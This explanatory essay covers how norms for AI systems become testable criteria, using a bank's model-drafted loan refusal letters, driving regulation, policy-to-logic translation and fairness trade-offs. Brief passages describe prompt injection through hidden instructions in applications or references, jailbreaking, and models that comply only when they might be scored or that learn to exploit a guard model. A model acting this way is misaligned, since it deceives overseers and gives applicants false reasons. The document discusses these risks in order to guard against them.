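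The hardest word to define is "determined". Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant fell 8 points short on credit history, 5 on debt and 2 on length of residence. Suppose a good income made up for part of this 15-point shortfall. The table shows which factors "determined" the refusal under four definitions, if she missed the cut-off by 4 points or by 12.

| A factor determined the refusal if... | Missed by 4 points | Missed by 12 points |
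|---|---|---|
| it cost her points compared with people who barely passed | Credit history, debt, residence | Credit history, debt, residence |
| it was one of her two largest shortfalls | Credit history, debt | Credit history, debt |
| raising it alone to their average would have got her the loan | Credit history, debt | None |
| it belongs to the smallest group of factors that would have got her the loan if raised together | Credit history alone, or debt alone | Credit history and debt |

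If every factor on which an applicant lost points counts as a reason, and the bank requires only that each reason in its letter be one of those factors, it can tell her only about length of residence. The letter would then omit the factors that account for 13 of the 15 points she lost.

Ranking the shortfalls prevents this, but an applicant who fell short on only one factor would still get two reasons, and the second would be a factor on which she did as well as the people who passed. An applicant who was 5 points short on each of six factors would hear about only two.

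Lawyers call the test in the third row a but-for test. A factor passes if the bank would have approved her but for that factor. The test suits an applicant who wants to know what to change. However, no factor passes when she missed by 12 points, because no single improvement would have been enough. If the letter must list exactly the factors that pass, a letter with no reasons would be correct for the applicants furthest from approval.

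Looking for the smallest group of factors solves that problem but can produce more than one answer. When the applicant missed the cutoff by 4 points, either credit history or debt would be enough, and the bank could always disclose whichever it preferred.

All four definitions also assume that each factor has its own points. Suppose a model takes off 12 points when a short credit history and high debt occur together, but none when only one is present. A common remedy from game theory, the Shapley value, averages each factor's effect over every possible order of adding the factors one at a time, which here assigns 6 of the lost points to each. A letter could then cite a short credit history as a reason, although it would not have lowered the applicant's score if her debt had been low.

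For an American lender, ranking by shortfall is probably safest, because the official commentary on Regulation B accepts methods of this kind. The bank could remove the method's oddest results by listing no more than four factors, all with a shortfall above zero, but the list still wouldn't tell the applicant the quickest way to get a loan.

### Obligations, exceptions and breaches

A definition of a true letter does not cover what the bank should do after sending a false one. Classical logic is little help, because it deals only with statements that are true or false. If the bank's rulebook contains the statement "every letter gives the true reasons" and the bank then records a false letter, the record contradicts the rule. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the rulebook no longer gives any guidance.

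**Deontic logic** distinguishes what ought to be from what is. It writes O p for "it ought to be that p". An act p is forbidden if O ¬p, where ¬ means "not", and permitted if it is not forbidden. In the standard version, O p means that p is true in every situation where everybody does what they should, so p can actually be false even though it ought to be true. The standard version also rules out conflicting duties, so p and ¬p cannot both be obligatory.

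The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that this version fails for duties that arise only after a breach. His example was a man who ought to help his neighbours, but the bank has the same problem. Let t mean that the letter gives the true reasons, and c that the bank sends a correction. The bank's position is:

1. The letter ought to give the true reasons: O t.
2. It ought to be that, if the letter gives the true reasons, the bank sends no correction: O(t → ¬c).
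3. If the letter does not give the true reasons, the bank ought to send a correction: ¬t → O c.
4. The letter does not give the true reasons: ¬t.

The first two lines imply O ¬c, because in every ideal situation the letter is true and no correction goes out. The last two imply O c. Together, the formulas imply that the bank both ought and ought not to send a correction, although nobody would find the four English sentences contradictory.

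Rewriting the lines doesn't solve the problem. If the third line becomes O(¬t → c), it follows from the first line alone, and so does "it ought to be that, if the letter is false, the bank burns its records". Ideal situations contain no false letters, so any claim about what happens in them after a false letter is trivially true. If the second line becomes t → O ¬c, it follows from the fourth, because an "if" statement with a false condition always counts as true.

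Logicians therefore introduced conditional obligations. O(c | ¬t) means that if the letter is false, the bank ought to send a correction. It holds because, when all situations are ranked from best to worst, the bank sends a correction in the best of those where the letter is false. The conditional obligation no longer conflicts with O ¬c, which is about the best situations overall.

Most engineers will not need this notation, but they need to write a separate criterion for what must happen after a breach. The bank could turn Regulation B's duty to correct inadvertent errors into a condition on a sequence of events, such as "a corrected letter goes out within ten days of the error's discovery". If the bank's software contained only the rule that letters must be true, it would have no instruction for handling the three hundred false ones.

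Exceptions are also hard to formalize, because they require a new fact to remove a conclusion, which ordinary logic doesn't allow. Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, simulate a self-driving car that must stay behind a full line but also make way for an emergency vehicle. If the rule about the line has no exceptions, the car has two incompatible duties when an ambulance approaches. A programmer can either write the exception into the rule or use **defeasible** rules, which hold unless a stronger one applies, and specify which rule is stronger.

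Constant and colleagues instead give the car different preferences in different legal contexts, so the ambulance changes which outcome ranks highest. They want AI systems to act lawfully as people do, "more often than not". This aim may be realistic, but it is weaker than meeting a criterion.

Regulators tend to list the exceptions to a rule. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane-keeping systems, requires the system to keep the car in its lane and lists four cases in which it may cross the markings on purpose. One is to form a corridor for emergency vehicles, but only where national traffic rules or the "common practise" of other road users require it. Sensors cannot measure common practice, so even a carefully listed exception can contain a phrase that people will interpret differently.

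### Clear cases and disputed ones

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of language **open texture**. His example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but as *Closing the Loop* (2026) recounts, it is much less clear whether it applies to bicycles, toy cars or a tank on a war memorial. Hart described a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt", where a judge has to exercise discretion.

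A longer definition helps only to a limited extent, because its words have disputed cases too. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) emphasises the role of precedent in Hart's account. Once a court has decided whether bicycles count as vehicles, the next court can follow that decision. *Metis AI* (2026) describes someone deciding whether a project has made "reasonable progress" under the vague terms of a grant. Nobody else is involved and nothing irreversible is at stake, but the terms still do not settle the answer.

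Suppose the bank adds the norm that letters must not mislead. A letter that cites a factor the model never used would clearly violate it, but people could disagree about a letter that gives two true reasons and then implies that the applicant could qualify next month. *Closing the Loop* argues that a formal check can still cover the structure of an argument about an open-textured rule, such as whether the argument addresses every required factor in the right order. The bank's software could check that a reviewer answered each of five questions about the letter, but not that the answers were right.

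Disputed cases can easily get too much attention. *Bye-bye, Bluebook* (2025) cites Hart's own warning against becoming "preoccupied" with them, and criticizes research on legal AI for concentrating on tasks that need judgement while neglecting well-defined rules. Cheerful paragraphs may be disputed cases for the bank, but whether a reason appears in the scoring record is mostly a well-defined question.

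Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, propose enforcing clear prohibitions and open-textured norms differently. They argue that developers can reward only behaviour that somebody scores, so a system that always obeys a rule and one that obeys only when it might be scored can look identical in training. For clear prohibitions, they would therefore use a fixed layer of software outside the trained model to make the forbidden action unavailable. For open-textured norms, including those against some forms of manipulation and misleading framing, they accept that developers may have to rely on trained dispositions, and they would add human oversight.

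Part of this would be simple for the bank. If ordinary software inserts the reasons, the bank only has to prevent the language model from editing them. The bank can enforce a duty in the same way by turning it into a prohibition, for instance by making it impossible to record a refusal until a letter is ready.

The enforcement layer can only block what it can recognise. Locking a field is easy, but the language model could still write next to it that "debt was not really the problem", and blocking that requires a component that can read the text. Baum and colleagues do not want another language model as the guard, because the first could learn to exploit its weaknesses. They allow trained components only where the system has to interpret facts or match concrete actions to the rules, and they acknowledge that these components remain open to attack. More of a norm may therefore be left to oversight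 than its wording suggests. The proposal is still attractive for the bank, since a locked field would prevent many false letters, though not every misleading one.

### How careful driving became an inequality

Regulators have turned part of a vague norm, driving carefully, into arithmetic. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that drive a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. Its general requirement, written in prose, is that the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

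For a slower vehicle that cuts in from the next lane, the regulation specifies when the system must prevent a collision:

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the difference in speed between the two vehicles. TTC, the time to collision, is how long they would take to touch if neither changed speed. Timing starts when the outside of the intruding vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The intruding vehicle must also keep its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

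The formula comes from a simple model of braking. As *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) interprets it, the automated car takes 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It gets 0.35 × v metres closer while reacting and v² / (2 × 6) metres closer while braking. It avoids a crash if the gap is larger than the sum of these distances, and dividing both sides of this condition by v gives the inequality.

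Suppose the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and a van cuts in at 64 km/h. The difference is 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, so the threshold is:

10 / 12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds

At that difference in speed, 1.18 seconds corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. If the van cuts in 15 metres ahead, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds and the system must avoid a collision. At 10 metres, the time is 1.0 second, and a crash would not breach this clause. If the difference in speed were 20 metres per second, the threshold would rise to 2.02 seconds and the gap to about 40 metres.

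The two constants now determine much of what "careful" means. If the regulators had assumed gentler braking of 4 m/s², the first threshold would have been 1.6 seconds, and a crash with the van 15 metres ahead would have been excusable. An appendix to the regulation contains a second formal version of careful driving, a model of a competent and careful human driver. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* explains that this driver first releases the accelerator and then brakes with increasing force, up to 7.59 m/s².

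The inequality leaves out many situations that a careful driver would handle. It does not apply if the van brakes as it cuts in or swerves over too quickly to meet the 0.72-second condition. It has no term for a wet road. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) criticises a similar formula in a draft EU rule for applying only once the other vehicle was 30 centimetres into the lane. The analysis calls this limit arbitrary and says it excludes common dangerous situations. In a very close cut-in, for example, braking may come too late and the car may need to steer away.

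A more basic omission is anticipation. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), from the European Commission's research centre, notes that the regulation's models include only two responses to danger, no reaction and full braking. The researchers' own model imitates defensive drivers, who slow down gently before an emergency develops. The researchers found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of situations that counted as unpreventable, and their model was also the best of four at classifying real traffic situations. They were testing their own proposal, but the general point is persuasive, since a collision that is unpreventable one second before impact can be easily preventable five seconds earlier.

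In addition to the inequality, the regulation has a prose requirement for anticipatory behaviour. It also states that the system may not fully avoid collisions in conditions other than those it specifies, but forbids the system to switch off or "unreasonably" change its control strategy in those conditions. The bank could similarly apply a formula to the reasons in its letters and keep "letters must not mislead" as a prose rule for reviewers.

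This example worked partly because instruments can measure distance, speed and time, and because everyone agrees that a collision is bad. The bank can use its stored points in place of instruments to assess its letters, but those points can't measure whether it meets a norm such as treating customers with respect.

### Software that translates policies into logic

Engineers worked out the cut-in formula by hand. Several groups now use language models to translate whole policy documents into logic, which would take much less work if the translations were reliable. The best-known commercial product is Automated Reasoning checks, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), uses a mortgage-approval policy as its example.

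The customer uploads the policy as a document, and the software converts it into variables, such as down payment and credit score, and rules that connect them. The customer inspects these and tests them on sample questions and answers. The software then translates each of a language model's answers into logic and compares it with the rules. According to *VERAFI* (2025), the product implements a method by Bayless and colleagues (2025), in which a language model writes the rules in SMT-LIB, a notation for solvers, which are programs that determine whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

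Suppose the policy requires a down payment of 20 per cent for a conventional mortgage. The answer "you can get one with 10 per cent down" is invalid, because it contradicts the rule. "You cannot get one with 10 per cent down" is valid. AWS calls the answer "you cannot get one" satisfiable, meaning that it could be true or false depending on facts the answer leaves out, in this case the size of the down payment.

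The solver's step is exact, but a language model does the translation and can misread either the policy or the answer. AWS claims "up to 99%" accuracy, which it specifies in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". The launch post does not describe the test behind this figure or give the share of wrong answers that the software approves. If the figure is the share of correct answers that the software recognises, a program that approved everything would score 100 per cent. AWS also acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

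*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested how well a language model could translate 372 prose policies on data access into executable code. The model produced fully correct code for 15.3 per cent of them when working directly from the prose, and for 50.3 per cent when the researchers broke the task into steps and added checks. This second system attempted only 206 of the policies and got about nine in ten of those right, so most of its failures were policies it left untranslated. A bank would much prefer those to wrong translations. "Correct" here means that the code passed the researchers' automated tests, which they distinguish from having exactly the same meaning as the original policy.

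*Inverting the Shield* (2026) reports a higher figure, 92.06 per cent accuracy, for translating safety policies from 16 sources, including OpenAI and Meta, into logic. A language model judged whether the translations were correct, and such judges can be unreliable. *FOL-Proof* (2026) compared language models with a rule-based checker on four sets of translations, using balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on correct and incorrect translations. A program that rejected everything would score 50 per cent. The majority verdict of three language models scored between 52 and 62 per cent, while the rule-based checker scored over 99. The researchers built that checker themselves, and the judge in *Inverting the Shield* may have been better than their three models, but the 92 per cent figure is hard to interpret until people have checked a sample of that judge's verdicts.

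*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses an ordinary program to find contradictions and rules that can never have any effect, and a language model to assess whether the translation keeps the original meaning. A missing rule is harder to notice than a contradiction because the remaining rules may be consistent with each other. Software that enforces the rules at run time cannot recover a condition that the translator left out, so *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking that each requirement in the prose has at least one formal rule.

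People can also check a translation from a good description of what it does. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool that works out which requests a policy allows and summarises them in readable form. On the hardest task in their user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39 to 93 per cent. They found that language models explained policies fluently but could not reason precisely about what the policies allowed. The bank's compliance officer should probably not accept the translator's own explanation of its formula as evidence that the formula is right.

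Even a perfect translation of the lending policy would not answer the refused applicant's question. Suppose her letter says she was refused because her down payment was 10 per cent. The solver can confirm that this is below the 20 per cent the policy requires. But the scoring model may have refused her because of her debt, which the policy document would not record. The letter would then be consistent with the policy but give the wrong reason. The solver could check the stated reason only if the bank also supplied her scores and its definition of "determined".

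### Whether alignment has a definable target

The bank at least begins with a written norm. Developers of general AI systems often have the much broader aim of aligning those systems with human values. Großmann argues that these values do not set a single, stable target. He distinguishes three difficulties: people disagree about what the target should be, it is hard to discover what they want and what an action will cause, and the target changes over time.

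Großmann's narrowest example concerns software that learns associations between words. Researchers who wanted to remove gender bias deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge which was a stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning. If this small task requires such a judgement, a formula for all human values would require an enormous number of them. He also cites work concluding that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand. That work is based on impossibility results in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences.

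An AI system may also help change the standard it is tested against, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". For example, if years of automated refusals taught applicants not to expect an explanation, a survey might find them content with letters that would once have angered them. A bank that used the survey to define a good letter would be judging its system by a standard the system had lowered.

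Großmann reports a reply by Gabriel and Keeling (2025), who accept that people's values differ. They propose aligning AI with principles chosen by a fair process, so that nobody has to identify the one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but objects that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process.

He is right that the problem moves, but it may become more manageable. People who disagree about policies or verdicts often accept the same elections and courts. The parties to UN Regulation No. 157 did not need a shared theory of human values to adopt 6 m/s² and 0.35 seconds. But a fair process could still produce a principle such as "be honest", and someone would then have to make all the choices that the word "determined" required.

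Großmann acknowledges that his argument largely doesn't apply to narrow targets. The bank can test whether a letter names the largest shortfalls without knowing what humanity values. But it does need to expect the rules to change. For example, once the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B, a lender that had based a formula on that test would have had to decide whether to keep the formula as its own policy.

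## Setting the scope, the tolerated failure rate and the order of priority

Suppose the bank settles on one meaning of "determined" and keeps its approval ratio as a policy of its own. It then has two formulas, but to tell whether its system passes, it must still choose which letters and decisions to count, how many failures to accept, and what to do when obeying one norm means breaking another. Engineers can estimate the effects of each choice, but they cannot calculate which effects are acceptable, because the choices determine which applicants the system's mistakes will harm.

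### Which letters count

The bank sends 10,000 refusal letters a year and tolerates false reasons in up to 2 per cent of them. Whether the bank stays within that limit depends on what it counts.

| What the bank counts | Number | False | Rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All letters sent in the year | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% | Pass |
| Letters in Spanish | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | Fail |
| Letters sent in the three weeks after the bank retrained its scoring model | 600 | 45 | 7.5% | Fail |
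| The language model's drafts, before other software compares them with the scores | 10,000 | 400 | 4% | Fail |
| Letters from a test in which staff hid instructions in made-up applications | 200 | 30 | 15% | Fail |

The counts are all correct, and all the figures except the test result describe the same system in the same year. If the bank counts all letters together, it accepts that 6 per cent of its Spanish-speaking applicants get false reasons, as long as the English letters are good enough to keep the overall failure rate acceptable.

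The yearly count also hides three bad weeks. A weekly count would reveal them but would also create false alarms. With 200 letters a week, five false letters are enough to fail, and a system performing at its normal rate would produce that many by chance in three or four weeks of the year.

It is harder to decide whether the limit should count failures that someone causes deliberately. An applicant could use a free-text box to tell the language model to cite only her length of residence, so that the letter looks better to another lender. She asked for the false reason, so the bank could reasonably leave her case out of the limit that protects honest applicants and set a separate limit for such cases. It would be much harder to defend ignoring cases where a landlord hid an instruction in a reference, because the applicant who uploaded the reference would get a false letter through no fault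 of her own.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers hostile users. It is part of a voluntary code of practice for companies whose general-purpose AI models could cause large-scale harm, which the AI Act calls systemic risk. Their safety measures must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's restrictions.

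The bank must also decide whether to judge the language model or the whole system. The model wrote 400 false drafts, but other software caught 250 of them. Judging the whole system makes more sense for the applicant, because a draft that never left the bank cannot harm her. It also catches faults outside the model, such as a printing template that cuts off the second reason. But a pass then depends on the checking software, so it doesn't show what would happen if another department used the same model without that software. The code of practice applies to models, not systems, but it accepts that a company should also consider the other software and computing resources that it can foresee people combining with the model.

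### How many failures are too many

A limit of one false letter in 100,000 would allow the bank an average of one false letter every ten years. If a software company supplied the same system to many banks and the system wrote ten million letters a year, the same limit would allow 100 false letters a year. A regulator might accept the first result but not the second, in which case the criterion needs to limit the number of failures as well as the rate.

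Any such limit is a standard for the system as a whole. Because Regulation B applies to every notice, a bank whose system passes with 150 false letters must still send a correct letter to each of those 150 recipients.

The bank's 2 per cent limit could apply to the average, to the worst-served group or to a total weighted by severity. An average lets good letters for one group offset bad letters for another. A worst-group limit prevents this because the bank must meet the limit in each language, so it would have to reduce its false Spanish letters from 60 to 20.

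This approach works poorly for very small groups. If the bank sends 20 letters in Polish and one is false, the rate is 5 per cent, but so few letters provide almost no evidence about the system. The bank can set a minimum group size to avoid judging the system on so little evidence, but then the limit no longer protects the smallest groups. New York's hiring audits left out a fifth of their ratios because the groups were too small.

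To take severity into account, the bank could give each kind of error a number of points. Suppose a letter gets 1 point if it omits one of the applicant's two largest shortfalls, 3 if it replaces one with a smaller shortfall, and 10 if it invents a shortfall she did not have. The bank allows 250 points per 10,000 letters. Its 150 false letters consist of 110 omissions, 30 replacements and 10 inventions, so the total is:

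(110 × 1) + (30 × 3) + (10 × 10) = 300

The system fails the points limit, although it passed the plain limit of 2 per cent. Another system with 220 false letters, all omissions, would fail the plain limit but pass the points limit. The result also depends on how serious the bank considers an invented reason. If the bank had given inventions 5 points instead of 10, its own system would have scored exactly 250 and passed.

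### Limits for aircraft and for AI models

Aircraft certification instead sets a separate limit for each level of severity, so that avoiding many small failures can never make up for a disastrous one. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, gives these limits as average probabilities per hour of flight. The limit is about one in 100,000 for a "major" failure, which significantly reduces safety margins and may injure people; about one in ten million for a "hazardous" failure, which could kill a small number of people; and about one in a billion for a "catastrophic" failure, which would kill several and usually destroy the aircraft.

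The last figure looks arbitrary, but it has a derivation, which the International Federation of Airworthiness explains. It starts from a goal of less than one accident per ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a typical large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, each of them can use up only a hundredth of that total:

(1 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

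The 100 is an assumption. If there were 1,000 such failures, each would have to be ten times rarer to meet the same goal.

The FAA warns in its guidance that these numbers are not accident-rate goals, and that a design that meets them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. Except in a few extraordinary circumstances, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, even if engineers calculate that the fault is very unlikely. A calculated probability of one in a billion isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

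For some emergency evacuation equipment, the FAA relies on particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead of a failure probability, because too many things affect an evacuation for anyone to calculate one. The bank could similarly rely on the locked reasons field if it cannot define a meaningful error rate for its rule against misleading letters.

The European code of practice has no equivalent of the one-in-a-billion failure rate. For each systemic risk, a company normally defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must also add a safety margin that allows for tests that underestimate the model, later improvements in its capabilities, and users who get around the safeguards. The company may release the model only if it determines that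 the risks are acceptable, but it chooses the tiers and the margin itself.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies must make these choices in advance, because this stops them from adjusting their tolerance when they want to release a model. The protection is limited, since a company may update its framework between models, although it must record what it changed and why. The best-known number in the European rules concerns scope. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but this threshold does not define how much risk is acceptable.

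Many developers already have policies of this kind, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates such policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates developers' policies, so a developer could score well even if its model exceeds the developer's own limits.

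xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) did contain numbers. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two of them. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", and its dishonesty rate had to stay below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure. These are formal enough to pass or fail, but the post calls them "near-meaningless", and it is easy to see why. A model that lied in 49 of 100 such tests would pass. If a model answered 1 restricted query in 20 and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

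The post also describes a dispute about scope. xAI wrote that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1 raised no serious concerns because few people would use the programming model as a general assistant. That may be a good reason, but the framework's limit had no exception for programming models, and xAI could have written one before testing the model. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026, so the limits from 2025 may no longer apply.

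### Fairness norms that cannot all hold

The bank could set a reasonable limit for every norm and still find that no system can meet all the limits at once. The best-known example concerns fairness between groups whose members default at different rates.

Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people apply for loans. Half of the younger applicants would default, but only a fifth of the older ones. The bank wants its refusals to be equally reliable for both groups, so in each group 80 per cent of the people it refuses should be would-be defaulters (a precision of 80 per cent). It also wants to miss the same share of defaulters in each group, 20 per cent. Together with the default rates, these two requirements determine how many people the bank refuses in each group and how many of them would have repaid.

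| | Younger applicants | Older applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters the bank refuses (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| All refusals, if 80% are defaulters | 500 | 200 |
| Good payers the bank refuses | 100 | 40 |
| All good payers | 500 | 800 |
| Share of good payers the bank refuses | 20% | 5% |

A younger person who would have repaid is therefore four times as likely to be turned down as an older one. As long as the bank keeps the other two figures equal at these levels, it cannot remove this difference by improving its software, because the table does not depend on how the system works.

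Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. Let p be the share of a group who would default, q the precision and m the share of defaulters the bank misses. Out of N applicants, the bank correctly refuses (1 − m) × p × N. For every correct refusal there are (1 − q) ÷ q mistaken ones, and the group contains (1 − p) × N good payers. Dividing the mistaken refusals by the good payers gives:

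false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q × (1 − m)

If q and m are the same for both groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must also differ. The formula gives a false-positive rate of 0.20 for the younger applicants (1 × 0.25 × 0.8) and 0.05 for the older ones (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8).

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The tool's defenders replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both sides were right about the numbers. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of white defendants. Under the formula, if the tool had equal precision for both groups and missed the same share of reoffenders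 in each, its false-positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The actual gap was larger because the tool also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. It considers three conditions. The first, calibration, requires that 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group default, and likewise for every other score. The second requires defaulters to have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same of good payers.

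A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of good payers. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its default rate p, so:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

Suppose x is 0.8 for both groups. The equation then requires y to be 0.20 for the younger applicants and 0.05 for the older ones, which breaks the condition on good payers. The only values of x and y that satisfy the equation for two different default rates are x = 1 and y = 0. Every defaulter would need a score of 1 and every good payer a score of 0, so the system would have to predict perfectly.

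All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups default at the same rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the default rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human loan officers as well as to software.

The bank could still equalise the false-positive rates in two ways. It could refuse an extra 120 older applicants who would have repaid, which would raise their rate to 20 per cent. Nobody would be better off, and precision for older applicants would fall from 80 to 50 per cent. Or it could refuse far fewer younger applicants, but lowering their rate to 5 per cent at the same precision would mean missing 400 of the 500 defaulters among them. Using a separate cut-off for each group might also be unlawful discrimination in itself.

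Even the default rates are uncertain, because the bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them and has to estimate the rest. A group may also default more often because of past discrimination, and the formula uses its default rate without correcting for that. As Chouldechova points out, fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The theorems show which combinations are impossible, but not which of the possible ones to choose.

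### Ranking, weights and floors

The bank's approval ratio adds another conflict. In the example, the bank approves 50 per cent of younger applicants and 80 per cent of older ones, so the ratio is 0.625 and the system fails. Suppose the bank's engineers build two alternatives that use different factors. The original system loses $10 million a year to defaults. The moderate version has a ratio of 0.81 and loses $14 million, and the near-equal version has a ratio of 0.95 and loses $30 million.

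Under a strict ranking, the bank satisfies its most important norm as far as possible and considers the next one only to break ties. If the approval ratio comes first, the bank must choose the near-equal version, even if that cost it $300 million. If losses come first, it must keep the original. A strict ranking works badly for norms that a system can always satisfy a little better, because the lower norms never affect the choice. It works well for a prohibition that most options satisfy. For example, the bank can rank a legal ban on disclosing a suspected crime above its duty to give reasons, since the ban rarely applies.

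With weights, the bank puts a price on each norm and adds up the results. Moving from the original to the moderate version raises the ratio by 18.5 hundredths and costs $4 million, or about $216,000 per hundredth. Moving from there to the near-equal version raises it by another 14 hundredths and costs $16 million, or about $1.14 million per hundredth. The bank should therefore choose the moderate version if it values a hundredth at between those two prices. Weights are more flexible than a ranking, and they require the bank to state what it is willing to pay. But they also allow a large enough profit to justify any breach, including thousands of false letters.

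Floors rule this out. The bank could require a ratio of at least 0.80 and then choose the qualifying version with the lowest losses, which is again the moderate one. But floors can conflict. If the bank also required losses of no more than $12 million, none of the three versions would qualify, and it would need a rule for which floor to lower. Floors also give no credit for exceeding the minimum, so the bank would choose the moderate version over one with a ratio of 0.94 and losses of $14.1 million.

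For the bank, a combination is probably best. Legal prohibitions come first, floors protect applicants, and the bank minimises its losses among the remaining systems. The European code of practice leaves developers a similar choice of priorities, but requires them to report how they intend a model to prioritise different kinds of principles and instructions.

### Priorities that come with the model

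A bank that buys a language model may find that the vendor has already set some of these priorities. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses that term for the range of recommendations an organisation can get from a model, given how its vendor trained it. The organisation can't get a recommendation outside this range by changing its instructions to the model.

Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, expresses this as a limit κ on how far a model's recommendations can move from their starting point. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If a model recommends one of two options with probability p under neutral wording, an organisation can make it favour the other only if:

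κ ≥ −½ × ln(4p(1 − p))

The right-hand side rises from 0.51 when p is 90 per cent to 1.61 when p is 99 per cent, so a firm default is much harder to overturn. Nobody can observe κ directly, so Park tested whether models changed their recommendations under pressure.

The main experiment used 20 business dilemmas, each with a protective option and one that served the company's interests. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either stop production or keep producing and monitor the contamination. Models had to answer with a single letter. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times under neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: demands from shareholders, a threat of bankruptcy, and competitors who had already chosen the less protective option.

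Park tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one before and one after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and respect its developer's values. Llama favoured the protective option in 10 of the 20 dilemmas before this training and in 19 after it. The two commercial models did so in all 20. Park then counted how often a model that had favoured the protective option switched under pressure. Llama switched in 20 of 30 cases before the training and in 5 of 57 after it. GPT-5 mini switched in 15 of 60 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60. Neither commercial model switched on physical safety or honesty.

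One dilemma is close to the bank's own. A company can deploy a highly predictive credit model that disadvantages applicants from regions with little past access to finance, or adjust it and lose some accuracy. Under neutral wording, both commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, always recommended the adjustment. When the company faced bankruptcy, Claude Haiku 4.5 still recommended it every time, but GPT-5 mini did so in only 14 per cent of its answers. Two banks in the same emergency could therefore get opposite advice from different vendors' models.

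In a second experiment, the two Llama versions ranked five groups with competing claims in eight business decisions. The untrained version put shareholders first in 69 per cent of its rankings and customers first in 8 per cent. The trained version put shareholders first in 28 per cent and customers first in 42 per cent. The overall inequality between the groups hardly changed, so the training had changed the order of priority without making the model more neutral.

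The evidence does not establish Park's conclusion that better prompting cannot solve this problem. The prompts were deliberately simple, and none told the model that the organisation had adopted a policy on the matter. The models were small and had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for a qualified answer. The untrained Llama chose the protective option 49 per cent of the time on average, which looks more like guessing than flexibility. A model whose advice does not change may also be right, as when it keeps recommending that a company admit its mistakes. The experiments do show that models have different defaults and that training can change those defaults a great deal.

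The bank can avoid much of the problem by using ordinary software, rather than a language model, to apply the floors and settle conflicts by the order of priority. If the bank does want a model's advice, it can follow Park's suggestion and test the model on the bank's own dilemmas before buying it and after each update.

### The bank's specification sheet

The sheet below fills in every parameter for the bank's two constraints. The values are one defensible set among many.

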